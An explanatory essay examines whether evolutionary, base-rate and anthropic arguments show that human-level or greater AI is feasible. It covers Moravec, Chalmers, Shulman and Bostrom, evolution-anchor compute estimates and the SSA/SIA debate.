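# Arguments from improbability and base rates about very capable minds, and what they show about feasibility

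## What do these arguments claim, and what would they have to show?

People use arguments from improbability and base rates to try to settle whether anyone can build a very capable mind, meaning one that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything people use their minds for. They don't have a design for such a mind, so they rely on facts about frequency, such as how often such minds have arisen or how often inventors have ended up with what they set out to make. Most of the literature concerns artificial intelligence, and the usual reasoning is that a remarkable mind exists, or that we should expect one to exist, so making one must be feasible. This reasoning takes four main forms.

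The best known is the evolutionary argument that engineers, who can plan ahead, can probably produce minds of human level because unguided evolution already has. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did. He thought the existence of intelligent animals should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes Moravec as a leading defender of the argument, but is mostly about whether the inference works.

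A different argument starts from the size of the universe. There are so many planets that even a very rare kind of mind should arise somewhere, and, according to this argument, anything that arises by accident cannot be very hard to make on purpose.

Others argue that humans are unlikely to be the most capable minds possible, because it would be a strange coincidence if the first species able to discuss the question had also reached the limit. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) similarly finds it unlikely that human processing comes anywhere near what physical law permits.

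The remaining argument is that inventors have repeatedly built things that sceptics had dismissed, so a new and ambitious project should have a chance of success close to inventors' past success rate. It relies on a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a group of comparable cases, and much of the dispute is over which cases are comparable.

### Possible, actual, feasible

Three claims about very capable minds are easily confused: that one is possible, that one exists somewhere, and that one is feasible for some particular agent. Possibility is easier to define than feasibility. An outcome is possible if neither logic nor physical law rules it out. Whatever has happened is therefore possible, so the existence of a single human being shows that minds of human level are possible.

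Political philosophers have done most of the work on defining feasibility, because people so often dismiss proposals like ending world poverty as infeasible. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, offer a rough starting point: a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. This leaves open what "could" means. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, propose that an outcome is feasible for someone if they have a reasonable probability of success when they try, with the time and resources they have. They reject bare possibility as the test because no law of logic or nature stops a person with no medical knowledge from performing a successful brain operation, yet nobody would call that feasible for such a person. They also don't require the outcome to be likely. A father may be so lazy that he will almost certainly miss his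 daughter's hockey game, but getting there is still feasible for him because he would easily manage it if he tried.

The same outcome can be feasible for one agent and infeasible for another. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) gives the example of a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad, where a fruit-pickers' union could bring in the harvest but one person working alone could not. Feasibility also depends on the date, because an agent may lack an ability today that it could acquire in ten years. The claim that human-level minds are feasible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom and by when.

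On this definition, a feasible outcome may never happen because nobody bothers to bring it about, and an outcome may happen without ever having been feasible. In *"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"*, Southwood and Wiens defend the second claim against a common political argument, that the abolition of slavery also once looked infeasible, so today's ambitious proposal may well be feasible. One of their counterexamples is Angelo and Maria Gallina, a Californian couple who bought tickets in two different lotteries in November 2002 and won both on the same day, at combined odds of 1 in 24 trillion. The Gallinas were trying to get rich and succeeded, but their success was a fluke, by which Southwood and Wiens mean that it fails to occur in a sufficiently high share of the possible worlds where the circumstances are the same. A plan that works only by a fluke is not feasible. They quote the philosopher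 David Estlund, who wrote that "actuality proves possibility, but not ability," using the example of drawing a named card from a shuffled deck.

Not everyone accepts this. J. L. Austin, writing in the 1950s, thought that if a golfer sinks a difficult putt, it follows in ordinary English that the golfer was able to sink it. On Lawford-Smith's yes-or-no notion of feasibility, an outcome is feasible if some agent has an action available that gives it any probability above zero, so whatever actually happens is feasible. This notion is about which actions are open to agents, including groups. A union, for example, may be able to affect the grape harvest even if one person can't.

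The disagreement is mostly over the word "feasible", since both sides can agree that relying on a double lottery win would be a terrible plan. Lawford-Smith thinks the yes-or-no notion is too permissive to be much use and prefers a graded one, which equates the feasibility of an outcome with its probability given the best action available. If buying those two tickets was the best the Gallinas could do, the feasibility of their double win was 1 in 24 trillion.

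Lottery cases obscure a further gap in these arguments. Feasibility applies only to what agents try to do, as Southwood and Wiens note, so it makes no sense to ask whether sunrise is feasible. Nobody was trying to produce humans, so the emergence of human minds was neither feasible nor infeasible. Anyone who reasons from evolution to engineering therefore needs a premise that connects how hard it is for minds to evolve with how hard it is to build them.

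The argument that humans are not the limit also needs a premise connecting possibility to feasibility. If physics permits minds far better than ours, then such minds are possible. That does not show that people can build them, since the untrained surgeon's operation is possible too. One of Chalmers's arguments goes beyond physical limits by adding that the brain is a machine and that people will acquire the capacity to emulate it. The claim about capacity is the one that bears on feasibility.

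### Chances and attempts

Two quantities help distinguish existence from feasibility. Let q be the probability that one attempt produces the outcome, and let N be the number of independent attempts, including any we have not observed. An attempt can be deliberate, such as a research programme, or not, such as evolution on one habitable planet.

Southwood and Wiens avoid defining flukes by probability, partly because in a deterministic world every event that happens has a probability of 1 given the exact starting conditions. To accommodate this worry, q can be read as the share of planets broadly like the early Earth on which minds appear. Its value then depends on how broadly one describes the early Earth, which makes all these arguments somewhat imprecise.

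A single attempt fails with probability 1 − q, so N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N,

which is close to Nq when Nq is small. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, use this formula throughout their analysis of life in the universe. Some invented numbers show what it does to the argument from size. Let q be 1 in 10^20 and let there be 10^22 suitable planets. The expected number of planets with minds is 100, and the chance that there are none at all is about 4 in 10^44. Existence somewhere is as good as certain. Yet on any given planet the odds are a hundred billion billion to one against, and a builder who faced the same chance per attempt and made a million attempts would succeed with a probability of about 1 in 100 trillion.

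A bigger universe raises N but doesn't change q. To establish feasibility, a defender of the argument has to show either that q is not tiny or that builders can do far better per attempt than nature did. The second may well be true, since engineers can keep what works and skip the wasteful parts of evolution, but the number of planets is no evidence for it.

### The lottery winner

Nobody has measured q for minds, so people have to infer it from what they observe. Bayes's rule says how. Take two rival hypotheses. The prior odds express how probable one is relative to the other before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. Then

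posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a lottery keeps its odds secret. Each ticket wins independently, with probability 1 in 10 if the lottery is generous and 1 in 10 million if it is stingy. A visitor initially thinks the lottery is a thousand times more likely to be stingy, so the prior odds on generosity are 1 to 1,000. The visitor then asks one ticket buyer, chosen at random, who turns out to have won. A win is a million times more likely if the lottery is generous, and multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of generosity after a single observation.

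Now suppose the visitor meets the same person on a television programme that interviews only winners. Because every guest is a winner, the evidence has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. This case differs from the previous one only in how the visitor learned that the person won.

The ratio is exactly 1 only if the programme is sure to find a guest. If the lottery sold just 100 tickets, a stingy lottery would produce a winner about once in 100,000 runs and a generous one almost always, so the mere existence of a guest would favour the generous lottery by about 100,000 to 1. If it sold a billion, both hypotheses would all but guarantee a winner, and the visitor would learn almost nothing from the guest's existence. This makes it hard to combine the argument from size with the evolutionary argument, because the more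 planets there are, the safer it is to expect a mind somewhere, and the less we can learn about q from the existence of one.

Human beings asking about their own origins are in a position rather like that of the programme's audience. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a hypothesis on which most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence with one on which only 1 in 10^1000 does. On either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because nobody could have observed some of the outcomes. Whether it brings the likelihood ratio all the way down to 1 is contested, and two rival rules for reasoning from one's own existence, the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption, give different answers. Other facts about life on Earth are less affected by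 this problem. For example, observers could have evolved on a planet without echolocation. Suppose echolocation evolves either on 1% of planets with observers like us or on all of them. Using the Self-Sampling Assumption, Shulman and Bostrom calculate that finding it on Earth favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1.

Track records can be biased in the same way without any cosmic selection, because people remember the inventions that worked. Southwood and Wiens consider someone who argues from how often moral goals once thought infeasible have been achieved in the long run, and their objection also applies to machines. A list of only successes will always show a success rate of 100%. An informative rate has to include the failures, which means deciding what counts as a separate attempt and finding attempts that left no trace. Southwood and Wiens doubt that anyone can do this for moral goals.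 It seems easier for inventions, at least where someone listed the projects before the results came in. Southwood and Wiens would rather ask how a past success came about and whether the same causes are at work in the new case.

Calling evidence weak means that its likelihood ratio is close to 1, not that the conclusion is false. In the lottery example, a visitor who had good reason to think the lottery generous before turning on the television still has that reason afterwards. A long run of randomly chosen buyers who all lost would be evidence against generosity, because its ratio would be well below 1. Showing that an argument from evolution or from track records is weak likewise leaves the feasibility of very capable minds as probable as it was on other grounds. Weak evidence can also add up. Ten independent findings that each favour a hypothesis by 2 to 1 together favour it by about 1,000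 to 1, but ten guests from the winners' programme leave the odds unchanged, because each appearance has a ratio of 1.

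## Does the fact that evolution produced human minds show that engineers can?

In 1976, Hans Moravec gave a rough reason for linking evolution to engineering, and philosophers have since tried to make the link precise enough to test.

### From Moravec to Chalmers

*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) argues that intelligence "need not be so difficult to construct as is sometimes assumed", because vertebrates and molluscs both include intelligent species even though their last common ancestor was a very simple animal with a primitive nerve net. Moravec attributed the disappointing progress of AI research to the computers of the day, which he estimated were about a million times weaker than a brain. He thought electronics could close that gap in a decade.

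Moravec compared AI to flight mainly to make a point about engines. Flight is very hard with a weak engine, as Samuel Langley found with his steam-powered aircraft. With a strong enough engine, even a shingle will fly, and designers can then work out the aerodynamics by experimenting with bad aeroplanes. Moravec expected computing power to do for AI what engines did for flight, so that researchers could get a system working before they understood animal intelligence.

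Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* returns to this analogy with an imaginary sceptic about flight, who points out that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. Both points would have sounded reasonable in 1900, but the Wright brothers flew three years later. Still, flight is only one example, and people cite it because it succeeded.

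Moravec also had a reason to expect engineers to be faster than evolution. He regarded cultural and biological evolution as essentially the same process, which tries many possibilities, keeps the best and combines successes from different lines. But culture also lets people exchange ideas on a huge scale and gives them some ability to predict how an idea will turn out before they try it.

A critical response from the same month survives in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) doubts that the AI ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. It also suggests that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. On this view, the field lacked ideas more than power, and clever animals are evidence only that suitable ideas exist.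 The comments add that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Evolution has to modify animals that already work, so engineers may have routes that evolution never had. For the same reason, animals' use of a mechanism such as neural nets is a poor argument that engineers must use it too.

Chalmers turned the idea into an argument with two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
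2. If evolution did that, then we can produce AI before long.

He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI (a system at least as intelligent as an average human) before long (within centuries). Defeaters are things like disasters, loss of interest or a deliberate ban, which would stop people from using a capacity they have. He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to produce such a system much faster.

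An obvious objection is that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises and counting extraordinary luck as a kind of miracle. The second premise becomes more plausible because it now covers only cases where evolution did not depend on a fluke. But the first premise becomes harder to defend, because what was textbook biology is now a claim about the odds, which anyone who suspects that humans are a fluke will reject. Chalmers still finds the first premise plausible. The revision clarifies where the disagreement lies but provides no new evidence about how lucky evolution was.

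### The argument from problem difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that people tend to run together. Their argument from problem difficulty treats evolution as evidence about how hard the task is, whatever method engineers end up using. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
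4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

The argument concludes that engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long. Shulman and Bostrom regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the last. The last premise is partly about motivation, since engineers might decide not to build it, but feasibility only requires that they would have a reasonable chance if they tried. To show feasibility, the argument could stop at "not extremely difficult", although that phrase doesn't specify how much time and money the engineers would need.

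Shulman and Bostrom explain "non-hard" by contrasting two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, many simple algorithms for intelligence are easy to find, small improvements lead smoothly up from the most primitive nervous systems, and most planets with life produce human-level minds. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life produces such minds.

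The last number is so small that even if every one of the roughly 10^24 stars in the known universe had a living planet, the expected number of planets with human-level minds would be 10^−976. Hard Intelligence is therefore plausible only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. Many rates between the two scenarios are also possible. If one living planet in a million produces minds, evolution is neither reliable nor hopeless at producing them, and an engineer would want to know which end of the range is closer to the truth.

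Each scenario combines a claim about algorithms with a claim about planets, and either claim can be true without the other. Suppose complex cells almost never evolve, but minds soon follow wherever they do. The chance per planet, q, would then be tiny, but engineers could ignore the obstacle. As Shulman and Bostrom note, people who run their computers on electricity don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. Conversely, a path that is easy for natural selection over a billion years in a real environment may be of little use to a laboratory with ten years and a simulated environment. So q is at best a rough guide to how hard the engineering is, and can make it look either harder or easier than it is.

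Whether our own existence supports the second premise, that minds evolve on most living planets, depends on whether we accept the Self-Sampling Assumption or the Self-Indication Assumption. Even if the premise is true, it doesn't follow that engineers can do what evolution did, and Shulman and Bostrom insist that this step needs its own evidence. One could support the step with optimism about human problem-solving, or about AI researchers' ability to find new techniques, but facts about evolution do not justify that optimism. Accepting the step only because human-level AI already seems achievable is circular reasoning.

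Too much optimism causes a different problem. If engineers are so clever that they will soon solve even the problems that defeat blind evolution, then it doesn't matter whether minds were hard to evolve, and the evolutionary premise becomes idle. Elementary probability shows how this works. Let E be the claim that minds are non-hard to evolve and F the claim that engineers can build them. Then

P(F) = P(F | E) × P(E) + P(F | not E) × P(not E).

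Evidence that minds are not hard to evolve (E) raises the probability that engineers can build them (F), by an amount that depends on the gap between P(F | E) and P(F | not E). Suppose someone gives engineers a 90% chance if minds are not hard to evolve and a 30% chance if they are. Raising P(E) from 50% to 80% then raises this person's P(F) from 60% to 78%. The same change moves a great optimist, who gives engineers 95% and 93%, from 94% to 94.6%, and a great pessimist, who gives them 5% and 1%, from 3% to 4.2%. The argument from problem difficulty therefore works best on people who think engineers are good, but not so good that the difficulty of evolving minds makes little difference to their chances.

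Comparisons between evolution and engineering could provide independent support for the step from one to the other, and Moravec and Chalmers both rely on them. On their accounts, as Shulman and Bostrom summarise them, engineers are already far superior in some areas and will probably overtake evolution in the rest. This forecast is only as good as the track record behind it. It also matters whether engineers must understand a mind before they can build one. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers, in a later reply to his commentators, answered that artificial evolution and machine learning could take a route quite different from that of human intelligence, and that researchers could copy a brain first and develop the theory afterwards. If Chalmers is right, engineers, like evolution, can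 produce things without understanding them, which makes it more reasonable to infer that they can build minds because evolution did.

### Rerunning evolution on a computer

Shulman and Bostrom's other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, does not rely on a general comparison between engineers' abilities and evolution's. A genetic algorithm is a program that generates many variants of a design, scores each with a "fitness function", and breeds the next generation from the best. If evolution found human intelligence without great luck, then engineers who reproduce the same amount of selection on a computer should get comparable results. The argument keeps the first two premises about evolution but replaces the claim about difficulty with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to recreate the relevant evolutionary history on a human timescale.

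One can try to check this claim with arithmetic. Shulman and Bostrom begin by leaving out most of the history of life. If the important discoveries for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, only the last billion years or less matter. The 1976 comments on Moravec made a similar point, that most of evolutionary history apparently passed at the lower levels, perhaps even before sexual reproduction.

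Scoring the candidates usually takes most of the computation in a genetic algorithm. Measuring a simulated animal's intelligence presumably requires simulating its brain while it develops and learns, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they would have 10^24 in total. This estimate is deliberately high, since many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Adding another factor of ten for birds, mammals, reptiles, tiny crustaceans and other animals brings the total to 10^25. Humans before agriculture account for less than a ten-millionth of that, because there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with under 10^11 neurons each.

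The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail one thinks is necessary. A very simple model takes about 1,000 floating-point operations (additions or multiplications) for each second of simulated time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of the cell membrane, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments cost 1,000 to 10,000 times more again, while models that treat whole groups of neurons abstractly might cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than real life. The required speed is then

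10^25 neurons × operations per second per neuron × 10^9.

FLOPS means operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total number of operations in a year-long run is about 3 × 10^7 times the FLOPS figure.

| Neuron model | Operations per second per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run (FLOPS) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
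| Simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure matches this arithmetic, but the lower one is a thousand times smaller than their own figures imply. The argument fails even with the lower figure. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were gaining a factor of ten about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would raise 10^16 to just under 10^31.

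There are good reasons to think engineers could produce intelligence with far fewer resources than evolution used. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, and the benefits of intelligence often don't outweigh the extra energy and slower growth it requires. Animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. Much selection acts on traits unrelated to thinking, such as immune defences against evolving parasites. Lethal mutations keep recurring, and natural selection makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. A population can also get stuck with a design that is better than similar designs but much worse than a very different one. An engineer running simulated evolution could move the population out of such traps, select for intelligence with steadily harder tests, and score each candidate on a short exam instead of simulating its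 whole life.

Nobody knows how much computing power all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A better estimate would require knowing what share of past selection favoured intelligence, how far the various savings overlap, and how the good designs are spread among the bad ones. The last of these is much of what we hoped to learn from the evolutionary argument. The evidence about evolution is compatible with both ends of the range. Starting from 10^37 FLOPS, a saving of 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^32, which is ten thousand trillion times the K computer's speed, while a saving of 25 leaves 10^12, which is one ten-thousandth of its speed.

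Other factors could increase the computation needed. The estimate covers brains but leaves out bodies and surroundings, which evolution did not have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would be a faithful copy of nature, and note that AI programs often develop in very abstract settings. But if microscopic physical accuracy were required, the computation would be infeasible, and testing real robots in real time might take millions of years. The commentator Arkady Plotnitsky worried that evolution may depend on more complexity than anyone can reproduce soon. Chalmers replied that engineers need not copy evolutionary history, only find a relevantly similar process that yields an intelligent system. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument that this can be done within centuries, but said he would be surprised if it could not.

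Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings in computation are large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed. They fall back on the argument from problem difficulty, which doesn't require estimating those savings but relies more on intuition.

### From the evolution anchor to the training runs of 2026

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar calculation in a report forecasting when AI would transform the world. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, she treated the brain as a "proof of concept" and offered six hypotheses about how much computation had gone into "training" it. For one of these "biological anchors" she counted only the computation a single brain does while it grows up, and for the evolution anchor she counted all the computation nervous systems had done since the first neurons. She multiplied about 10^16 seconds by about 10^25 operations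 per second to get 10^41 operations. This is close to what Shulman and Bostrom's figures give for the most abstract neuron models, and far below what they give for realistic ones.

Cotra meant the evolution anchor as a cautious upper limit and gave it only 10% of the weight in her final forecast. Critics have mostly argued about the number. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) objected that the estimate left out the computation needed to simulate the environment. A survey of the criticisms, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, lists an estimate of 10^60 operations for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. It favors a thermodynamic limit of about 10^45. Erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy, and the Earth can only get rid of so much heat, which limits the computation that could have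 taken place here. The survey also lists a proposal by Marius Hobbhahn to cut the anchor's weight to 3%, on the grounds that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient.

The largest training runs as of 2026 appear to be about 14 orders of magnitude short of Cotra's evolution anchor and more than 17 short of Shulman and Bostrom's figure for simple neurons. The institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Estimates for newer models are somewhat higher. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts another 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27. These are outsiders' estimates, since the companies don't publish the details.

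The gap has been closing faster than one would expect from Shulman and Bostrom's numbers, mainly because companies now spend much more on each run. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 10^41 operations would be about 20 years away, although spending cannot keep growing this fast indefinitely. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that even Cotra had underestimated the annual growth in effective compute, a measure that also counts better algorithms.

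Developers train language models largely by adjusting them to predict the next word better, not by rerunning evolution. However capable one judges GPT-6 Astra to be, OpenAI built it with about a hundred-trillionth of the operations in Cotra's evolution anchor. The abilities of such systems are direct evidence about what engineers can build, and would be equally good evidence if human evolution had been a fluke.

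### Evolution as an upper bound

Defenders can reply that the calculation only sets an upper limit on how much trial and error engineers would need, so nobody has to rerun evolution. If evolution made minds with a certain amount of trial and error, engineers need no more than that, because they can at worst imitate it and will usually do better. Sempere disputes the figure but accepts this reasoning. He thinks that rerunning evolution, or using as much computation as it did, would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans.

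We know how much computation one successful run of evolution took, but the expected computation needed for a success includes the failed runs too. If each run takes C operations and works with probability q, the expected number of runs until one works is 1/q, and the expected total is C/q operations. If minds evolve on most planets with life, C and C/q are nearly the same. If they evolve on one in a million, the upper bound rises by six orders of magnitude, from Cotra's 10^41 operations to 10^47, which is the largest correction for selection effects in the survey of her critics. Under Hard Intelligence, it rises by a thousand orders of magnitude and is too high to be useful. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* asks whether selection effects undermine the upper bound. They do unless there is separate evidence that q is not tiny, so the bound depends on the same disputed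 premise as the rest of the evolutionary argument.

Even a sound upper bound on the computation required may be too high to settle feasibility. If we know that a project needs at most 10^41 operations, we can answer a sceptic who thinks no amount of search would ever suffice, but we still can't tell whether 10^27 operations would be enough.

A better version of the reply looks at how brains grow rather than how they first evolved. Human genomes reliably produce human brains in every generation. Even if the first human-level brain was a fluke, its genes made the next one almost routine, whereas the Gallinas' double lottery win made them no likelier to win again. Chalmers remarks in passing that biological reproduction, which is certainly feasible, is currently the standard method of creating human-level intelligence.

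The human brain shows that a human-level mind can run on an object that fits in a skull and uses about 20 watts. The inherited instructions for growing it are not very long. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. These facts would hold whether such brains evolve on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000. But growing a human mind also takes a cell to read the genome, a womb, and years of upbringing among other people. Some of Chalmers's critics thought that AI would lack a body and a culture. He answered that builders could supply both by giving the system a robotic body and other intelligent systems to interact with.

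Reliable development also gives engineers something to copy, which links this reply to Chalmers's argument from brain emulation. An emulation is a simulation detailed enough to reproduce roughly how the brain behaves. The emulation argument doesn't depend on how easily brains evolve. Selection effects don't weaken it either, because every evolved civilisation has brains to study, however unlikely those brains were to evolve. Chalmers came to think that doubts about complexity and selection effects left the evolutionary argument best suited to "a secondary role", with emulation as the main argument.

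Reliable development does not show that anyone can copy a brain. Parents make new minds using machinery they inherited, without knowing how a brain works, so their success is no evidence that an engineer could do the same in silicon. The engineer would need instruments that record a brain in enough detail, some knowledge of which details matter, and hardware to run the result. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom have suggested that this may be possible within decades. Chalmers is a little sceptical and allows up to three centuries: the rest of this century to simulate cells and their connections well, another for whatever remains inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

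Copying human minds would also take engineers only to about the human level. Chalmers points out that reproduction is not obviously a method we can extend, since getting better at it would not make our children geniuses. He adds that past a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately does not make the emulation more intelligent. Emulations might run on faster hardware or work together in large groups, and researchers might learn enough from them to design something better. But evolution has not produced a mind well beyond our own that engineers could copy.

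## How much can we learn from the fact that we exist?

Both the argument from problem difficulty and the upper bound on computation require evidence that q, the chance that a given planet produces minds, is not tiny. The obvious evidence is that minds evolved on the one planet whose history we know in detail. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about how strong this evidence is, and in extreme cases their answers differ by a factor of 10^1000.

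### Sonar and intelligence

As the example of echolocation showed, if Earth could have lacked a trait, the fact that it evolved here is evidence about how easily it evolves. But intelligence must have evolved on any planet whose inhabitants ask how easily it evolves. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman therefore warns engineers not to assume that sonar and intelligence are about equally hard to produce just because both evolved here.

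Selection effects are common in ordinary research. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives the example of a telephone poll, which provides no information about the opinions of people without telephones. A pollster can correct for this, at least roughly, because it is clear whom the poll was meant to represent and whom it missed. It is much less clear what population we are a sample of. On what Shulman calls the naive view, Earth is a typical planet, and the evolution of minds here is good evidence that q is high. On a rival view, Earth is typical only of planets with civilisations. Minds evolved on all of those planets, so their evolution here is no evidence about q.

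### The firing squad

An observation we were bound to make can still be evidence. The best-known example comes from the debate over fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life requires the constants of physics to fall within narrow ranges. Some philosophers take this as evidence for a designer. Elliott Sober objects that we could not have observed constants hostile to life, so the probability of finding them suitable is 1 whether or not there is a designer.

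The philosopher John Leslie imagines a prisoner who faces a firing squad, hears all the marksmen fire, and finds himself alive. Sober's reasoning implies that, because the prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, he has no new reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. That seems plainly wrong. Suppose there are ten marksmen, each of whom misses by accident one time in a hundred. The chance that they all miss by accident is 1 in 10^20. Even if the prisoner had beforehand put the chance of a plot to miss at one in a million, he should now think a plot about 10^14 times more likely than an accident.

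Philosophers disagree about where Sober's reasoning goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* explains that Sober treats as background knowledge both that we exist and that if we exist, the constants must be right. Together these entail the evidence, so its probability must be 1. Jonathan Weisberg thinks the selection effect consists only of the conditional claim. For the prisoner, that claim is "if I am alive to observe anything, they missed", and knowing it does not make an accidental miss any more probable. Matthew Kotzen instead counts facts about how an observation came about as part of the evidence. *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* also rejects the objection from observation bias, while *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument* defends a similar objection by reasoning from the first-person perspective.

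Leslie's story shows that a selection effect need not reduce the likelihood ratio to 1, but whether evolution resembles the story is less clear. The prisoner existed before the shots and could have asked in advance whether he would survive. Even if 10^20 prisoners faced such squads, so that luck would spare about one of them, each prisoner's chance of surviving without a plot would still be only 1 in 10^20. Leslie's prisoner is like the ticket buyer whom the visitor to the lottery chose at random. Nobody picked out Earth before minds evolved here, so our evidence may be only that some planet succeeded, which is unsurprising if there are enough planets. A similar question divides philosophers over whether fine-tuning supports a multiverse.

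### Evidence that was never news

Bayes's rule describes how to revise beliefs after learning something new, but we were never unsure whether we exist. If we already give our existence a probability of 1, conditioning on it changes nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, after a 1980 discussion by Clark Glymour.

A common solution is to ask what someone who did not yet have the evidence would have believed. Bradley Monton, a critic of the design argument, and Robin Collins, a supporter, both apply this approach to fine-tuning. Monton admits that the approach is strange in this case, because the imagined reasoner would have to be unaware of their own existence. Brewer and colleagues have a less strange version, in which a professor writes a program to analyse the memories of whoever uses it. The professor doesn't know whose memories those will be, so they can assign probabilities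 to them without ignoring anything they already know.

Another solution treats our existence as background knowledge and updates only on new discoveries. Dorst and Dorst, in *Splitting the (In)Difference*, point out that we already knew life exists, while the discovery that it required fine-tuning is new. Applied to evolution, this would mean updating on what biologists have discovered about how minds evolved. If they found that some step in human ancestry required an extremely unlikely chemical accident, that would be evidence about q, and we could learn from it without deciding how probable our existence was. But this approach no longer uses our existence itself as evidence, which is what the evolutionary argument set out to do.

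### God's Coin Toss

The two main rules for reasoning from the fact that we exist are the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). Under SSA, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the actual observers in your reference class, the group of observers with which you compare yourself. Under SIA, you should treat your existence as favouring hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Philosophers usually combine SIA with SSA, and Shulman and Bostrom use "SIA" as shorthand for the combination. They introduce the rules with the God's Coin Toss thought experiment.

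Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You know all this and find yourself in one of the rooms, but you don't yet know its number.

If you accept SSA, you should still think heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone in your reference class is in your position either way. Then you learn that your room is one of the first ten. Everyone has such a room if the coin landed heads, but only 10 people in 1,000 do if it landed tails. The likelihood ratio is 100 to 1 in favour of heads, so the probability of heads becomes 100/101, or about 99%.

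If you accept SIA, then before you know your room number you should think tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people who could be you. Learning that your room is one of the first ten multiplies the odds by 100 in favour of heads, which makes the two outcomes equally likely.

| Rule | Probability of heads before you know your room | Probability of heads once you know it is one of the first ten |
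|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

SSA probably seems more natural at first, since the coin is fair. Shulman motivates SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin and calls one number from the telephone directory after heads and a hundred after tails. If the show calls you, the odds are clearly 100 to 1 for tails. A defender of SSA can reply that the people in the directory exist whether or not they are called, as Leslie's prisoner existed before the shots, whereas in God's Coin Toss nobody exists beforehand to find out whether they will be created.

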